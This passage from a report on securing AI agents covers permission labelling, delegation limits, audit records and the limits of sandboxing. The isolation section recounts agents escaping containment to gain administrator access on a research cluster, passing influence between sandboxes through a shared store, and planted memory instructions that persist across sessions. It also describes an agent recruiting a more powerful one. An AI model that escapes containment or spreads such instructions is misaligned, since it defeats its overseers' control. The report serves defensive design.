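Information-flow systems label data instead of tools. According to Surapani and colleagues, one such system, Fides, tracks both the confidentiality and the trustworthiness of data as the agent works, and enforces its policy with fixed rules. SEAgent gives everything from one tool the same label, but a system that labels data, like Fides or CaMeL, can in principle distinguish a colleague's email from a stranger's in the same inbox. A cautious system loses this precision once a model has read both emails, because it then has to treat the model's answer as no more trustworthy than the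 stranger's email.

### Splitting duties and limiting what accumulates

Separation of duties means that no single principal can complete a sensitive operation alone. One measure of it, from Snyder's take-grant analysis, is the smallest number of subjects that must act before a right can spread. Raising that number from one to two helps only if the second party is likely to refuse. In the ServiceNow demonstration, a harmless agent recruited a powerful one, which did not refuse. Two agents that run the same model and read the same poisoned document may well make the same mistake, so a person or a program with fixed rules is a better second party.

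Short-lived permissions also limit the damage, because nobody can reuse a token later if it expires when the task ends. They also leave administrators less forgotten access to clean up. Longer tasks need renewals, though, and a program or person has to decide whether the task still justifies the access.

Expiry also doesn't remove what the agent has read. Anthropic warns that an instruction planted in an agent's saved memory or project files takes effect again each time the agent starts. The agent might then have a new, valid token while the hostile instruction is still in place. Surapani and colleagues describe this as a later session inheriting a decision about authority that no person made.

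Their September 2026 review proposes seven requirements for authorising agents, drawn from the failures described in its 89 sources. They include the following:

| Requirement | What it demands | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Every call traces back through a verified chain of principals | Rebuilding the chain when each organisation checks only its own part |
| Explicit delegation | The grant names the operations, resources, recipients, duration and purpose | Expressing an ordinary-language task in a form that a service can check |
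| Narrowing at each hand-off | No agent passes on more than it received | Proving this across systems that describe permissions differently |
| Limits on aggregation | The task limits the combined use of information, not just each tool | No reviewed mechanism does this |
| Limits in time | Permissions expire and can be revoked as the task changes | Saved memory can carry influence into later sessions |
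| Enforcement during the run | Software checks the agent's calls as it works | Cloud providers' controls restrict types of tool but don't know which task justifies a call |

Surapani and colleagues present the list as a proposal, not a complete theory. They consider aggregation the least satisfied requirement. Suppose an agent is arranging cover for an absent employee. It might read the employee's calendar, travel claims and insurance correspondence, each for a plausible reason. Together, these could reveal a medical condition that none of them states. A check on each call would approve all three, because only the combination reveals more than the agent needs to know.

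Some systems, such as Zhu and Wang's, can forbid combinations that somebody anticipated, and an information-flow system can stop the contents of a confidential file from reaching an email. Neither approach stops an agent from drawing a conclusion the task didn't call for when the agent may read every source and the user may see the answer. Software would have to determine how much the task justifies learning and what someone could infer from everything the agent has already read. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that ties cumulative use of information to the original task, so an organisation can discover such a violation only by examining the records afterwards.

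Money is easier to limit than inferences because amounts can be added up. For example, a counter shared by an agent and all its sub-agents could cap their total refunds for the day.

### Records that let a person contest an action

A person who disputes an agent's action needs evidence of what they delegated and how it led to the action. Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for calls that carry a valid credential but can't be traced to a task that a person authorised. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. An organisation with one untraceable system would fail this standard, so the other 72% may still be able to trace some actions.

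A useful record includes the original task, the delegation chain, the tool's inputs and outputs, and the rule or approval that allowed the call. It should also link each action to the earlier steps it depended on. One system in the review, PCAS, records these links as each step runs, so an investigator can find what led to an action and rerun or repair only the affected steps. Such a record can show which emails an agent had read before it made a payment, but not which of them influenced the decision.

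A digital signature can prove that the holder of a particular key approved a delegation, but not that this person intended every action the agent later took. If Dana approves "sort out the overdue invoices" and the agent pays a disputed bill, her signature doesn't show whether she agreed to that payment. Surapani and colleagues argue that more cryptography won't solve this problem. They suggest asking a person to approve consequential actions, or proving formally that an action falls within the original instruction.

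The agent must not be able to alter its records, so they belong in storage that accepts additions but not changes. Linking each entry cryptographically to the previous one makes later tampering visible. Complete logs also create a risk, because they may hold personal data, access details and the agent's reasoning in one place. An organisation has to decide how long to keep the logs and who may read them.

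Strict isolation can make records harder to obtain. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams found that their monitoring software could not record activity inside the product's virtual machine, because the boundary that contained Claude also blocked the software. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this doesn't replace live monitoring.

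The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and to let people oversee and interrupt them. Surapani and colleagues note that only some agents will count as high-risk, even in fields such as healthcare and employment, and that the Act specifies outcomes but not a design.

### Is isolation enough?

The case for isolation starts with how poorly some companies have applied it. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) recounts that an OpenAI team saw an agent posting to the improvised message board in late May and did nothing. OpenAI acted in early July, after the agents' traffic crashed the package service. It then rebuilt the machine without patching a known flaw in the machine's operating system, and by 19 July the agents had administrator access to a research cluster. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes,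 believes even an openly available model from 2025 could have escaped with the right harness. He thinks people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI had sounder sandboxes.

On this view, companies mostly need to do what security engineers already recommend. After defeating auto mode, Rehberger advised running unattended agents in a sandbox, restricting their network access, monitoring them and keeping credentials away from them. Willison agrees, and distrusts lists of supposedly safe commands. He prefers to assume that a command can do anything its process is allowed to do, and to limit what the process can do.

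In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accept much of this. They think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and that extra spending on control is likely to achieve more than extra spending on alignment. But they don't consider control solved, because the methods have to improve along with the agents. They also want organisational changes to make sure companies use the tools they have. OpenAI's slow response supports this point, since a better sandbox would not have made anyone act on the warning in May.

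In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) endorses a finding that an off-the-shelf virtual machine, an ordinary form of isolation, can't contain a modern agent skilled at hacking.

Stronger sandboxes would address that objection, but not Green's point about communication. OpenAI's agents left messages in a shared package store that changed what agents in other sandboxes did. If personal assistants influenced each other the same way through email, Slack and shared documents, Green argues, the result would have "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs" (a worm is a program that spreads by itself from one computer to the next). Green adds that OpenAI has shown that models will pass on self-replicating instructions, though no such attack has appeared outside tests.

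A store that every agent can write to is fairly called a hole in the sandbox, and OpenAI could have given each agent a separate, read-only copy instead. An email assistant can't be isolated this way and stay useful, because it has to read what strangers write and send text that other people's assistants will read.

Isolation does little to limit what an agent does at a service it is allowed to reach. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) gives the example of an agent that handled gym reservations. Its permissions specified which service it could call, but not whose reservations it could act on. A sandbox can control access to the booking service, but the service or a check in front of it has to limit which bookings the agent may change.

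How much isolation reduces risk depends on what the agent needs to access. When Claude runs code for a user of the claude.ai website, it works in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's own computer. Strong isolation covers most of the risk to the user there, but it also limits what Claude can do. An agent that manages a company's invoices needs access to the company's inbox and bank account, and the most damaging thing it can do is make a payment that both services accept.

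For that second kind of agent, Surapani and colleagues recommend checks in several places, because no single place provides enough information. The most information about the task is available close to the model, but a check there is the easiest to bypass, while a check at the bank is hard to bypass but may have only a valid credential and a payment to work with. The network boundary could limit the agent to the bank, a gateway could limit the amount and the recipients, and the harness could compare the payment with the invoice the user asked about. Someone then has to keep the three sets of rules consistent whenever the company takes on a new supplier.
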